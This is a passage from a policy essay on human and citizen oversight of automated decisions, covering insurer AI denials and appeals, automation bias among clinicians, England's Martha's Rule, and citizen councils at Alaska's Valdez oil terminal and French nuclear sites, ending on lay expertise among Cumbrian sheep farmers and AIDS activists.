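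A better way to find the error rate is to have experts review the files from a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the federal health department (HHS OIG) did this for 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2022) reported that 13 percent of the coverage denials sampled from 2019 were for care that met Medicare's rules, as were 18 percent of the refusals to pay for care already given.

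Patients appealed 7.5 percent of denials in 2019, and insurers overturned a little over 80 percent of those, or about 6 percent of all denials. If all of these were among the 13 percent that the inspector general considered wrong, only about 7 or 8 percent of the unappealed denials were wrong. People seem to appeal mainly when they have a strong case, which is reassuring about those who don't appeal. But if 13 percent of the 2024 denials were wrong, that would be about 530,000, well above the 380,000 that insurers overturned. The 13 percent estimate is also seven years old, and insurers' software has changed a great deal since.

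A more recent investigation shows that an overturn rate alone reveals little. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients often recover after a hospital stay. Insurers overturned 95 percent of the denials that patients appealed. According to AHA, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict, handled half of all the requests and denied 14 percent of those it handled, compared with 11 percent where insurers handled requests themselves and 9 percent at other contractors.

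Insurers overturned 97 percent of naviHealth's appealed denials, barely more than the overall figure. naviHealth's higher denial rate is a better reason for suspicion, though its patients may have differed from the others. The inspector general concluded that some patients initially lost necessary care. The AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* notes that the inspector general's report also raised concerns about denials that nobody appealed.

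Overturn rates also depend on who hears the appeal and whether an outside reviewer checks the denials that are upheld. In a companion report, the rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 percent. The inspector general has suggested that Medicare Advantage plans may examine appeals more closely because every denial they uphold goes automatically to an outside reviewer. That could help explain why their overturn rate is higher than in Medicaid managed care, where outside review is not automatic. If so, a high overturn rate is partly a sign that the appeal system works, and an insurer could improve its statistics by rejecting more appeals.

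### Why so few people appeal

In the Commonwealth Fund's survey of 4,589 privately insured working-age adults, one in five said that an insurer had denied care a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year. About half of those appealed. Many of the others thought an appeal would make no difference, and many doubted that they had the right to appeal or did not know whom to contact.

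The gap between the appeal rates of half in this survey and 11.5 percent in Medicare Advantage probably comes partly from how denials and appeals are counted, as well as from differences in persistence. Insurers count every denied request, including small ones that a doctor's office resolves by ordering something else. People answering a survey are more likely to remember denials that mattered to them, and may count a phone complaint as an appeal.

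Their pessimism was partly justified. Among those who challenged a prior authorization denial, 30 percent got the recommended care, a quarter got approval for a different treatment, and a third got nothing. Nearly 80 percent of those who received an answer waited at least two weeks for it. Only a third of people who disputed a bill for care they had already received got the amount reduced or cancelled.

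Waiting can also cost money. Some patients in the Commonwealth Fund's focus groups said providers had threatened to send their unpaid bills to debt collectors while the insurer was still considering the appeal. Oscar, a man in his thirties whose insurer refused to pay for laboratory tests, paid the bill himself because he feared for his credit record. His decision was reasonable, but the statistics don't distinguish him from someone who accepted the denial as correct.

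Insurers have little financial reason to fix this. If about 91 percent of denials stand, a company can lose most of its appeals and still save money on the treatments it wrongly refused. That doesn't prove that any insurer refuses care hoping patients will give up, though John, another focus group member, suspected this when his insurer cut off his physical therapy.

### Appeals written with AI

An appeal letter has to connect a patient's records to the plan's criteria, which is tedious for a doctor's office and difficult for most patients. Language models are good at this task. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes tools, some of them free, that draft appeals from a patient's medical information, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. Unell (2026), in *AI Denials & AI Appeals*, gives the example of an insurer that demands an X-ray before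 it will pay for an MRI. If a California regulator has already overturned such a decision, the software can reuse the regulator's wording.

These tools help with some of the obstacles that people described to the Commonwealth Fund. A patient can use them to learn that she has a right to appeal, find the address and produce a letter in minutes. However, the tools cannot supply facts missing from the documents. A model given Marian's file would have no therapy notes to cite, although a good one might prompt her to say whether she had done any therapy. The letter may also cite a guideline that doesn't exist or misquote a policy, so someone needs to check it before it is sent. HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, does not cover technology companies that receive records directly from patients.

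KFF's overturn rates do not separate appeals with AI-written letters from the rest, so they cannot show whether those appeals succeed more often. If more people appeal because of AI tools, the overturn rate may well fall, because many of the new cases will be weaker. Suppose appeals doubled to 23 percent of denials and 40 percent of the additional ones succeeded. The overturn rate would drop from about 81 to 60 percent, but insurers would reverse 13.9 percent of all denials instead of 9.3 percent, and more patients would get their treatment.

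More appeals would also mean more work for the physicians who decide them. If patients had appealed every denial in 2024, insurers would have had almost nine times as many cases to reconsider. Insurers would be tempted to have software read the appeal letters and draft replies for physicians to approve. KFF cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in which 84 percent already used AI or machine learning for some purpose.

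### Laws that require a clinician to decide

American lawmakers have mostly responded to automated denials by requiring that a human make the decision to deny. DistilINFO, a health industry news site, counted nine states that had passed laws on AI in prior authorization or claims review by 28 April 2026. Illinois bars automated processes from refusing care as medically unnecessary on their own, and only a "clinical peer" may do so. Alabama requires insurers that use AI for prior authorization to base the result on the patient's own history and circumstances.

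Other states focus on transparency about the software. Utah requires companies to disclose their use of AI to patients, doctors and the state insurance department. California requires periodic checks of a tool's accuracy, and the Texas insurance commissioner may inspect an automated system at any time. These rules may be more useful than a clinician's signature to someone challenging a decision, because they can reveal that software was involved and how it performs.

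Under federal rules, Medicare Advantage plans may not decide medical necessity with software that ignores the individual's circumstances, and a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid managed care, only a person with appropriate expertise may deny a service, though the federal regulations do not mention AI.

State laws generally don't protect most workers with employer coverage. These workers belong to self-insured plans, in which the employer pays medical costs itself and hires an insurer only to administer the plan. A federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, generally exempts such plans from state insurance rules. State laws also tend to apply only to disputes about medical necessity, so they may not cover a purely administrative refusal. Congress could weaken them further, because the Trump administration has asked it to override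 state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, while keeping general consumer protection laws.

In KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials*, Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, criticized most of the state bills he had seen for requiring a human to sign off on the AI's proposals without specifying what that involves. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had used an automated system to help reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A licensed doctor working at that speed might satisfy a badly written law without reading the files.

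### Whether human reviewers correct software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's answer despite having good reason to doubt it. Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by asking 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent.

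Training does not seem to eliminate automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI critically. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. One group saw only sound advice, and the other saw advice with errors planted in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85 percent for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73 percent.

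Both studies used planted errors and artificial conditions, and neither tested insurance decisions. Reviewers may take more care when a real patient is involved, or less when they have several hundred files to get through. But the results are a good reason to doubt that having a doctor review the software's output will remove most of its mistakes. The same doubt applies to the human intervention that European data protection law provides for.

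Reviewers can miss unfairness even when they have enough time. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes a workshop held that year where participants worked through health and welfare cases in which developers had built a system around the assumptions of the staff who were supposed to check it. Those staff would have struggled to notice the system's unfairness because they had the same bias. This was a discussion among experts, not an experiment, but the point is plausible. If an insurer's doctors have long been too strict about spinal injections, software trained on their decisions will look accurate to them.

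The high overturn rates are consistent with this. A doctor who approves a proposed denial usually sees the software's answer and the file it used. A doctor hearing an appeal also has a letter explaining why the answer is wrong, often with new records attached. Under the Medicare Advantage rules, this doctor cannot be the one who issued the original denial. People are probably much better at correcting software when somebody gives them a reason to, so an easy appeal may protect patients better than requiring a doctor to sign every denial.

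Insurers could also have a doctor read records like Marian's and write down a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation. The doctor would then have less opportunity to defer to it. This would take longer, but an insurer could do it for a random sample of cases and learn how often its doctors' decisions differ from the software's recommendations.

### Martha's Rule

Even nine days is too long for a hospital patient who is getting worse by the hour. In England, such patients and their families can start a much faster review.

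Martha Mills died at King's College Hospital in London in 2021, aged 13, after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle and developing sepsis. Her parents had told staff they were worried, and a coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care sooner. Her mother, Merope Mills, campaigned for a right to a second opinion, now known as Martha's Rule. NHS England, which oversees the English health service, began introducing the rule at 143 hospital sites in 2024 and in September 2025 announced its extension to every acute hospital.

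Under the rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers. Any staff member who thinks colleagues are not responding to a patient's deterioration can ask a different team for a review. Patients, families and carers can also request one at any hour, usually by phoning a number displayed around the hospital. The reviewers are typically nurses and doctors from the critical care outreach service.

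NHS England counted 4,906 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, and said that 241 of them, about 5 percent, had led to potentially life-saving interventions. In the first two months it counted 573 calls, of which 286 needed a clinical review for acute deterioration. Fifty-seven of those reviews changed the patient's treatment on the ward, and another 14 led to an urgent transfer, for example to intensive care.

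A success rate of 5 percent would be poor for an insurance appeal but seems well worth having here, because a needless call leads to a short visit, while a missed deterioration can be fatal. The figures cannot show how many lives the rule saved. Ward staff might have noticed some of the 241 patients an hour later anyway, and nobody knows how many families were worried but did not phone.

The rule should work when software has missed a patient's deterioration, because a caller doesn't have to prove that anyone made a mistake or even know that software was involved. English hospitals already rely on the NEWS2 scoring system, which gives adult patients points for abnormal breathing, oxygen levels, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Software often adds up the points, and a total of 7 triggers an emergency response.

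Suppose a man has a score of 4 and his daughter notices that he is muddled. A nurse who has never met him may have recorded him as alert. New confusion adds 3 points, so his correct score is 7. The daughter has supplied the missing input, as Rosa Keller could by proving her true mobility score, but the daughter needs no documents and gets an answer the same day. The reassuring score on the screen could still mislead the reviewers, so they should examine him before they look at it.

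Martha's Rule would not fix the software for the next patient. If a fault affected many patients, the outreach team would receive separate calls about them, perhaps months apart, and the rule does not require anyone to look for a pattern. A hospital could look for one by saving the score displayed at the time of each call and comparing it with what the reviewers found at the bedside.

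## Permanent citizen councils at hazardous sites

People who watch the same system for years are more likely to notice a recurring fault than staff who deal with one complaint at a time. Permanent citizen councils provide this long-term oversight at some dangerous industrial sites, including the oil terminal at Valdez in Alaska and France's nuclear plants. The councils were not designed with AI in mind, but their members have long faced operators that have most of the data, experts and money. Residents overseeing a utility's rationing software would face the same problem.

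### How Alaska got its council

In 1987 a few people from Cordova, a fishing town on Prince William Sound, asked the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company to set up a citizens' group to advise it. Alyeska, which runs the Valdez terminal for the oil companies that own it, refused. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into the sound. The citizens asked again that summer, and Alyeska agreed.

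John Devens, the mayor of Valdez at the time, later became the council's executive director. In *Community Involvement Versus Big Oil* (2000), he recalls that a committee in Valdez was discussing the danger of a large spill less than six hours before one happened. He blames the companies, the regulators and the politicians for the disaster, but adds that most Alaskans weren't paying attention either.

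Congress reached a similar conclusion in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which noted a widespread belief that complacency in industry and government had contributed to the spill and proposed involving local citizens as a remedy. This argument for lay review holds whether or not residents know more than engineers, because residents have more to lose and so more reason to keep watching after everyone else has stopped paying attention.

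### What the statute provides

The Act created two councils, one for Prince William Sound and one for nearby Cook Inlet. The rules, now in Title 33, section 2732 of the U.S. Code, give the Prince William Sound council 13 voting seats. Six go to interests that a spill would harm: commercial fishing, fish farming, Alaska Native organisations, environmental groups, recreation and tourism. The governor fills these from lists that the groups supply. Seven towns and boroughs choose their own representatives. Nine federal and state agencies send non-voting members, and the oil companies have no seats.

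The companies belong instead to an association whose four members represent the terminal's owners, the tanker owners, the state and the federal government. The council sends its recommendations to this association.

The council can carry out its own research, and it must review the scientific work that the law requires of the operators. It must also set up two standing committees of council members, other citizens and technical experts. One designs a programme to monitor pollution and can hire universities to do the work. The other reviews spill plans, observes drills and checks the standards for tankers.

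A federal agency must consult the council before taking substantive action on a permit or a rule for the terminal, except in an emergency. If the association rejects or significantly changes a recommendation, it must send the council written reasons within five days.

This duty to respond binds only the association, not the agencies. The five days run from the association's decision, not from the date of the recommendation, so the association could leave a proposal unanswered for a year without breaking the rule.

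The funding rule is stronger because operators need approved oil spill response plans, and under the Act those approvals are effective only while the operators pay for the council and the association. In return, the council's role is purely advisory, and the Act bars the organisations it creates from suing anyone over matters arising under the section, except to enforce a contract.

### The council that actually exists

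Most of these provisions do not apply directly to the existing council, the Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council (PWSRCAC). Its founders incorporated it in December 1989 and signed a contract with Alyeska the following February, six months before the Act became law. Subsection (o) of the U.S. Code section treats the rules on seats, consultation, written reasons and funding as satisfied if two conditions are met. Alyeska or one of its owners must fund the council for as long as the pipeline operates, and the President must certify every year that the council serves the Act's purposes and broadly represents the region. The Coast Guard now handles the certification.

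As a result, nobody formed the four-member association. Patty Ginsburg and two colleagues at the council explained what followed in a 1993 article, which Steiner (1994) circulated in *Proposal to establish a nationwide network of Regional Citizen Advisory Councils*. Alyeska receives the advice instead, and federal agencies have no obligation to consult the council, although the Coast Guard in particular made an effort to.

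The table compares the statute with the council's position under the contract. The details come from the article, Devens, PWSRCAC's summary of the agreement (*Contract between the Council and Alyeska*) and its latest application for certification (*2025 Recertification Evaluation*, 2025).

| Feature | Under the statute | Under the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | The governor fills six seats and municipalities fill seven | 19 member organisations appoint their own representatives |
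| Research | Own research and two required committees | Own research and five volunteer committees |
| Entry to the terminal | No express right | The same access as state and federal officials |
| Operator's records | A duty to review legally required scientific work, but no general right to records | Some provision for information requests, which the council has found hard to enforce |
| Consultation by federal agencies | Required before substantive action | Voluntary |
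| Reasons for rejecting advice | In writing within five days, from the association | Some provision for timely replies from Alyeska |
| Money | Up to $2 million a year, adjusted for inflation | About $4.27 million in the 2025 financial year |
| Duration | The life of the pipeline | The life of the pipeline |

The founders gained a right of entry that Congress had left out and kept the power to do research, but they lost the provisions that would have required others to consult them and explain themselves. The funding rule still protects them indirectly, because if Alyeska broke the contract, the statute's ordinary rules would apply again and the companies would have to pay for a new council or lose approval for their spill plans. Devens doubts that Alyeska would have signed if it had not expected the law to pass.

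The $4.27 million is probably worth no more than the original $2 million, because American prices have more than doubled since 1990, but it is still a lot of money for a lay body. By 2000 PWSRCAC had 17 full-time staff, and it can hire engineers, chemists and lawyers when it needs them. Some of its work is fairly cheap. It budgeted $150,460 in 2025 for a programme that has tested mussels, sediment and water for oil since 1993.

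The council's right to enter the terminal is more secure than its access to records. Alyeska sends the council two reports every morning, on tanker schedules and on the availability of spill response vessels, and tells it about every spill. But after a fire near a crude oil tank in August 2023, the council asked both Alyeska and the state fire marshal for the investigation report, and more than two years later it had not received a copy. The council knew in outline that a malfunction had probably let oxygen into a hot dryer, but it could not check the finding or judge whether Alyeska's proposed correction was enough.

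### Advice that changed practice

In 1991 the council questioned whether the escort vessels in the sound could control a tanker that had lost power. It worked with the shipping companies and regulators to draft a proposal for a study, then shared the cost with the companies. According to Devens, the results led to new escort procedures, tighter restrictions and stricter performance requirements. A second joint study, which took 18 months and ended in 1996, led the companies to bring in more capable escort vessels.

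The shared funding seems to have been important, because a company can more easily dismiss a report its critics commissioned than one it helped design and pay for.

The campaign over tanker fumes is harder to interpret. Tankers loading at Valdez in the early 1990s released about 43,000 tons of vapour a year, including benzene, which causes cancer. The council asked Alyeska to capture the vapour. Alyeska said it would do so only if the law required it or someone traced a health risk to the terminal. In November 1993, nearly three years after the council took up the subject, Alyeska announced that it would install vapour controls. But federal rules were about to require them anyway, so the council may have brought the change forward by only a few months, if at all. Alyeska later got permission to fit the controls at two of its four loading berths.

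More recently, current and former Alyeska employees at the terminal brought safety concerns to PWSRCAC, some about a 2022 incident in which snow and ice broke vents off oil storage tanks. The council commissioned an investigation, which in 2023 reported unacceptable safety risks. The council says Alyeska then did substantial work on the recommendations, including an outside audit, more training and a review of overdue maintenance. Alaska's two senators also asked the Government Accountability Office to examine how federal and state agencies oversee the pipeline. The council still hears from worried employees and considers some gaps in government oversight unresolved.

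Nearly all this evidence comes from the council's own staff and directors, who want the council to look useful. Their account is easy to believe where Alyeska and the regulators took part in a study and then bought new vessels. It would be much harder to show that the council has prevented spills, because Alaska and Congress tightened many other safety laws after 1989.

### Advice that regulators refused or delayed

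Alyeska's spill plan for the terminal contains a matrix that guides decisions about protecting sensitive places nearby. In 2017 Alyeska proposed a new version. The council argued that it would leave a fish hatchery and the Valdez Duck Flats, a tidal wetland, unprotected in a large spill. The city of Valdez and a local fisheries association also objected.

The state environment department approved the change in October 2017. PWSRCAC's *Valdez Marine Terminal Oil Discharge Prevention and Contingency Plan* (2018) records that the council, the city and a fish-farming corporation jointly requested an administrative hearing the following month. The dispute resembles one over power rationing because the objectors were challenging a rule written in advance about which places get protection in an emergency. The council had the expertise to understand the rule and the standing to appeal, but could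 not stop the department from approving it.

Another dispute, ongoing since 2019, concerns the asphalt liners beneath fourteen crude oil tanks at the terminal. The liners are meant to keep leaked oil out of groundwater. They are almost 50 years old and lie under three to five feet of gravel. Investigations between 2014 and 2017 found cracks and holes in them, and the council recommended that the state make sure they would work.

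The council paid for research on ways to test the liners without digging them up. In a 2023 report, its experts concluded that an electrical method could find leaks, and that Alyeska would need to test at least 20 percent of the liner area to have confidence in the rest. Alyeska ran a trial of the method in July 2024. In February 2025 the state gave Alyeska until July 2026 to start inspections and until November 2028 to finish them. In August 2025 Alyeska announced that it would flood the liners with water instead, so the council had to start assessing that method. By then, according to PWSRCAC's *SCS Update* (2026), the council had gone through informal reviews with the state and requested a formal hearing. Its review team included a lawyer and two engineering firms.

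If the inspections finish on time, a full answer about the liners will come more than nine years after the recommendation. The council deserves some credit for keeping the question open. A volunteer group with no budget would probably have given up or been unable to show why 20 percent was the right figure.

### Can a council be independent of the company that pays for it?

The council gets almost all its money from the company it watches. The council spends that money under a contract the company can audit, and the two sides renegotiate the amount every three years. Some people told Devens that a third party should set the budget to protect the council from pressure. After a dispute over an audit in 2010, the council agreed to review its compliance with the contract every year (PWSRCAC, 2024).

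The council replies that its contract gives Alyeska no control over how the council operates, and that federal law protects its funding. Devens accepts that an industry-funded group will always face some suspicion, and says the council has to rely on its work to answer that suspicion.

Some of that work supports him. The council and its Cook Inlet counterpart filed PWSRCAC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council* (2008) in the Supreme Court, siding against Exxon, then one of Alyeska's owners, in the litigation over the spill. The council has also appealed against approvals that Alyeska wanted, and published the 2023 findings on safety. A body that Alyeska controlled would be unlikely to do any of this.

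Subtler influence is harder to rule out. To join the risk study that ended in 1996, the council's four representatives had to promise not to share some of the companies' confidential information with the public or the rest of the council. Critics objected, but the council judged that taking part on those terms was better than staying out. It was probably right, given the new escort vessels, but the other directors then had to trust conclusions they could not fully check.

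Since 1995 the council and Alyeska have also followed a "no-surprise" policy, under which each side warns the other before acting and tries to settle differences face to face. Devens considers the council more effective since it stopped criticising the companies mainly through the press. A sceptic could say that the companies have made the council more deferential, and both may be true. The policy would do real harm only if it kept safety information from residents, and the council holds its board meetings in public and publishes its reports.

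Alyeska officials have also questioned the council's independence, asking whether board members represent local people or pursue personal agendas. The council answers that each director serves at the pleasure of a town or organisation, which can replace one who stops representing it. In practice this supervision can be weak. Devens reports inactive and absent directors, and communities that know little about the council's work. In the first years some volunteers gave 20 to 40 hours a week, which few people with jobs could keep up.

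The councils' greater weakness may be their lack of power. Congress modelled the Alaskan councils on those at Sullom Voe, an oil terminal in the Shetland Islands that Congress described as the safest in Europe. Ginsburg and colleagues point out that the elected Shetland Islands Council had authority over the harbour and owned half of the association that ran the terminal. Its members also sat on the environmental advisory group that Congress copied, so the oil companies had good reason to take that group's advice seriously. Congress reproduced the advisory group without the local government's power, which in Alaska belongs to state and federal agencies that the councils can only try to persuade.

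The Shetland advisory group was also much more secretive. It met in private, and its advice stayed confidential unless the islands' council chose to release it. Alyeska's officials wanted a similar arrangement in Alaska, arguing that people compromise more easily without publicity. The Alaskan directors refused because most of them represented public bodies and believed that residents would not trust a group that met in private. They also had more need of publicity because they had no formal power over the companies.

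### France's local information commissions

France relies on local government instead of a contract with industry. For each major nuclear site, the president of the elected council of the *département* (roughly a county) sets up a local information commission (*commission locale d'information*, or CLI). The Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire's *Décret no 2019-190 du 14 mars 2019* (2019) contains the detailed rules.

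At least 40 percent of a commission's members must be elected politicians, from members of parliament to town councillors. Environmental associations and the trade unions that represent workers at the site must each have at least 10 percent of the seats. At least another 10 percent must go to a mixed group of local business interests, medical professions and people who know about nuclear matters or public communication. In theory, politicians could therefore hold up to 70 percent of the seats, and one of them always chairs the commission. If the site is in a *département* on a national border, the neighbouring country also gets members.

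The union seats in France are useful because workers often learn of a safety problem first. Alaska's council has none, so Alyeska's employees had to approach it on their own initiative.

Under French law, operators, the nuclear safety regulator and other state services supply information to the commissions, which must regularly pass on what they learn to the public. A commission can put questions to an operator and, by majority vote, refer a matter to the regulator or to ministers, but the decree's rules for the commissions set no deadline for any of them to reply. Representatives of the operator and the regulator may attend meetings and speak, but not vote, and they receive the same documents as the members. This makes discussion better informed, but it also makes it hard for a commission to examine an operator's claims without the operator seeing its working papers.

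A commission must hold at least two full meetings a year and at least one that is open to the public. If it has not met for two months, a quarter of its members can force a meeting on a specific question. This lets a minority raise a subject that the chair would prefer not to discuss.

Commissions can also order their own expert studies, and the public can see the results. Their funding is less certain than in Alaska, because the decree sets no amount and leaves the *département*, the state and other local authorities to agree on how to finance the work. Unless a commission has become a separate association, the *département*'s staff run it and the *département*'s elected council votes on its budget. Members are unpaid.

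This arrangement makes a commission depend on local politicians instead of the operator, and those politicians may value the plant's jobs and taxes. They could weaken the commission without interfering in its work, by giving it too little money to hire an expert. The Alaskan council has an awkward funder but a guaranteed income, which may be better for a body that needs to pay for technical work over many years.

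There is less evidence of what the French commissions have achieved. ASNR's *Les commissions locales d'information* (2025), an exhibition panel from the current nuclear safety regulator, gives two examples of proposals from the commission at Gravelines, on the Channel coast. Its members asked for a floating barrier to protect the plant's water intake from pollution at sea, and for the automatic telephone warning system to cover a larger area. Both requests are sensible, and local people are well placed to make requests like these. But the panel presents them as proposals, not as changes that the operator or the authorities adopted.

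### What would transfer to an automated control system

A regulator that wanted a permanent citizen council to oversee a utility's rationing software could easily adapt Alaska's funding rule. Its approval of the utility's emergency plan would be valid only while the utility paid for the council. The council could then hire its own engineers, so its members would not need to understand the software themselves.

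Access would need a different definition, because a visitor to Valdez can see a broken vent, but a tour of a control room would reveal little about a ranking formula. The council would need the current settings, the logs, the test results and a way to run the software on imaginary shortages. It should also have an explicit right to incident reports, since the Alaskan council has struggled to get one. Just as the Alaskan council observes drills, this council could watch the utility rehearse a shortage and ask why one district lost power before another.

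Residents may find it easier to measure the effects of power-rationing software than those of pollution. The Alaskan council needs cooperation from Alyeska and the regulators to collect its samples near the terminal. People know when their own power is off, so a council could compile the hours lost in each district and compare them with the utility's figures.

Alaska's timetable would be far too slow for disputes about software. A liner stays in the ground for 50 years, so a nine-year dispute about it may still end in time to matter. But a utility can change its software in an afternoon, and the version in question might no longer exist by the time the council had commissioned a study. Written reasons five days after a decision would not solve this. The statutory duty to consult before acting, with its exception for emergencies, is a better model, but someone would have to define which changes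 are large enough to require consultation. If every minor update required it, the council would receive more notices than it could handle and the utility would delay useful repairs.

The council would also need rights against the software company. In Alaska, the council's contract is with Alyeska, but other companies own the terminal and run the tankers. The shippers avoided any formal agreement with the council, and Devens describes relations between them as rocky at times. A council overseeing a utility could face a similar problem, because the utility might truthfully say that it cannot hand over test results that only its supplier has. The simplest solution would be for the utility to require the supplier's cooperation when it buys the software.

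If one supplier sells the same software to 40 utilities, 40 councils could waste money examining it separately. The French commissions have a national association that shares experience among them and orders studies. A similar body could test the software once, leaving each local council to examine its own utility's priorities and data.

The allocation of seats is the hardest feature to copy. Oil spreads along a particular coast, and French law counts a town as concerned if it lies in a plant's consultation area or emergency planning zone. A utility at least has a known service area. But the Alaskan seats go to towns and organised interests, and a resident with an oxygen machine at home may not belong to any organisation. A utility's council could easily end up with members from hospitals, factories and the chamber of commerce, which can already influence the utility. Someone would have to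 reserve seats for patients who depend on electricity at home and help them attend.

A permanent council also needs people who stay interested. The founders of the Alaskan council had lived through a disaster, and even their energy faded. Devens concludes, with regret, that it usually takes a catastrophe to create such councils. Software that gives some districts slightly longer power cuts every winter may never cause an event that outrages a whole region. Paid staff could keep the work going between crises, but they could not replace residents who had lost interest.

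The permanent council model mostly fails for the braking threshold in a driverless car, because the pedestrians at risk share no town, trade or shoreline from which to choose representatives. A lottery could still select a fair sample of them to serve for a few weekends rather than 30 years.

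## What lay people know, and what citizens' juries have shown

A lottery can give a panel a fair mix of pedestrians, but few of them will know anything about braking software. Whether that matters depends on the panel's task. The panel might make a value judgment, such as how many needless stops are worth one fewer injured pedestrian. It might look for facts the engineers overlooked, such as that nobody tested the car with people in wheelchairs. Or it might check a technical claim, such as the manufacturer's figure for how often the software detects a child at dusk. People who disagree about whether lay reviewers are competent often have different tasks in mind.

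### What the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew

Sociologists have argued about lay knowledge for decades, often over the same two cases. In one of them, thunderstorms in early May 1986 washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and other parts of upland Britain. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep there for three weeks, expecting the lambs to be safe to eat by then, but in July it extended the ban indefinitely. Nisbet (2026) reports in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that about 9,000 farms were affected and that the last restrictions ended in June 2012.

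The forecast failed because government scientists had assumed that the caesium would soon bind to the soil, as it does in lowland clay. Upland soil is acidic and peaty, so the caesium stayed loose, plants took it up, and the lambs kept eating it.

*Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne's 1992 paper based on interviews with the farmers, describes several things they knew and the scientists didn't. Officials advised the farmers to keep their lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys until caesium levels fell. The farmers knew that the valleys had very little grass, that the lambs would strip it within days, and that the damage would carry over into the next year's breeding. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether bentonite, a clay mineral, could lock up the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition behind fences and ruin the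 experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later abandoned the experiment for the reason the farmers had given.

All of this knowledge was about sheep, grass and running a farm. Scientists, not the farmers, discovered the mistake about the soil over the next two years, and some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had warned the government at the time. Better use of other scientists could have prevented the bad forecast, so the forecast is a weak argument for lay review.

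Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the coast below them. Scientists replied that they could tell the sources apart, and that the samples from the hills matched Chernobyl. Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old contamination contains relatively little of it. The ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 was about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample and two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout. The scientists later conceded that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at Sellafield.

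So the farmers were right to doubt the official account, but some of their reasons proved little. One farmer had noticed that steam from the site's cooling towers met the hills roughly where the contamination was worst. Others pointed to the secrecy about the 1957 fire, which was a good reason to distrust the authorities but not evidence of where the caesium had come from.

The farmers had better grounds for their judgments when they could watch the scientists work. One farmer saw an inspector retest 13 or 14 sheep that had failed the radiation check, and only three failed again. The inspector had to hold the counter against each animal's backside, which was difficult because sheep jump about. The farmer could tell from this that the readings were unreliable, but not which ones were right.

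Wynne's evidence has limits. He interviewed the farmers after the scientists had made embarrassing mistakes, and nobody counted how often the farmers' own predictions failed. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a Times Higher Education review of a book that seems to follow Wynne's approach, is less flattering to local people. It summarises the book as finding that they had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

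Relations in the hills did improve. According to Nisbet, farmers helped the monitoring teams and discussed the readings with them. In 1997 experts proposed several alternatives to monitoring, including dosing sheep with Prussian blue, a compound that reduces how much caesium the gut absorbs. Farmers and other interested groups rejected many of the proposals, partly because the measures might spoil the lamb's image as an organic product. The restrictions ended after specialists calculated that the most exposed consumers would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts of radiation a year, below the usual reference level of 1 millisievert. The farmers could judge which measures would work on a hill farm, but this calculation needed specialists.

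### What AIDS activists knew about drug trials

*The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) is a study of American activists who changed how researchers tested AIDS drugs. In the 1980s many researchers wanted their trials to include only similar patients who took no other medicines, because differences between patients can make a drug's effect harder to detect.

The activists knew how patients reacted to these rules. Many patients joined a trial to get a drug they could not get otherwise. Some lied about their medical history to qualify, and others secretly took forbidden medicines during the trial. Terry Sutton, who was at risk of going blind from an infection, could not join a trial because he had already taken another drug for it. His roommate was putting off treatment altogether to stay eligible for a better trial later.

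Patients who secretly take the drug being tested can spoil a trial's results. Suppose 60 percent of patients improve on a drug and 40 percent improve on a placebo. If a quarter of the placebo group secretly obtain the drug, about 45 percent of that group will improve, and the measured benefit will be 15 percentage points instead of 20. An activist who knows that patients are doing this therefore knows something about the data that the statistician may not.

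The activists still had to learn the science to get a hearing. Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, started by listing every word he needed to understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. The virologist Douglas Richman told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student for the mistakes in Harrington's first lecture, but Harrington had since become a "very sophisticated important contributor".

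Activists eventually became voting members of the federal committees that oversee AIDS drug trials. They also won support for admitting a wider range of patients and letting participants take other medicines. They succeeded partly because of their knowledge, but also because they had taken one side in an existing dispute among professionals about how strict trials should be, and because they could bring more than a thousand demonstrators to an agency's headquarters.

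The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men. As they became experts, they grew distant from other activists, and some came to favour the stricter trials that the movement had once attacked. Five days on a citizens' jury would not give anyone Harrington's expertise. Years on a permanent council like Alaska's might, but a person with that much training is no longer a typical member of the public.

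### Who counts as an expert

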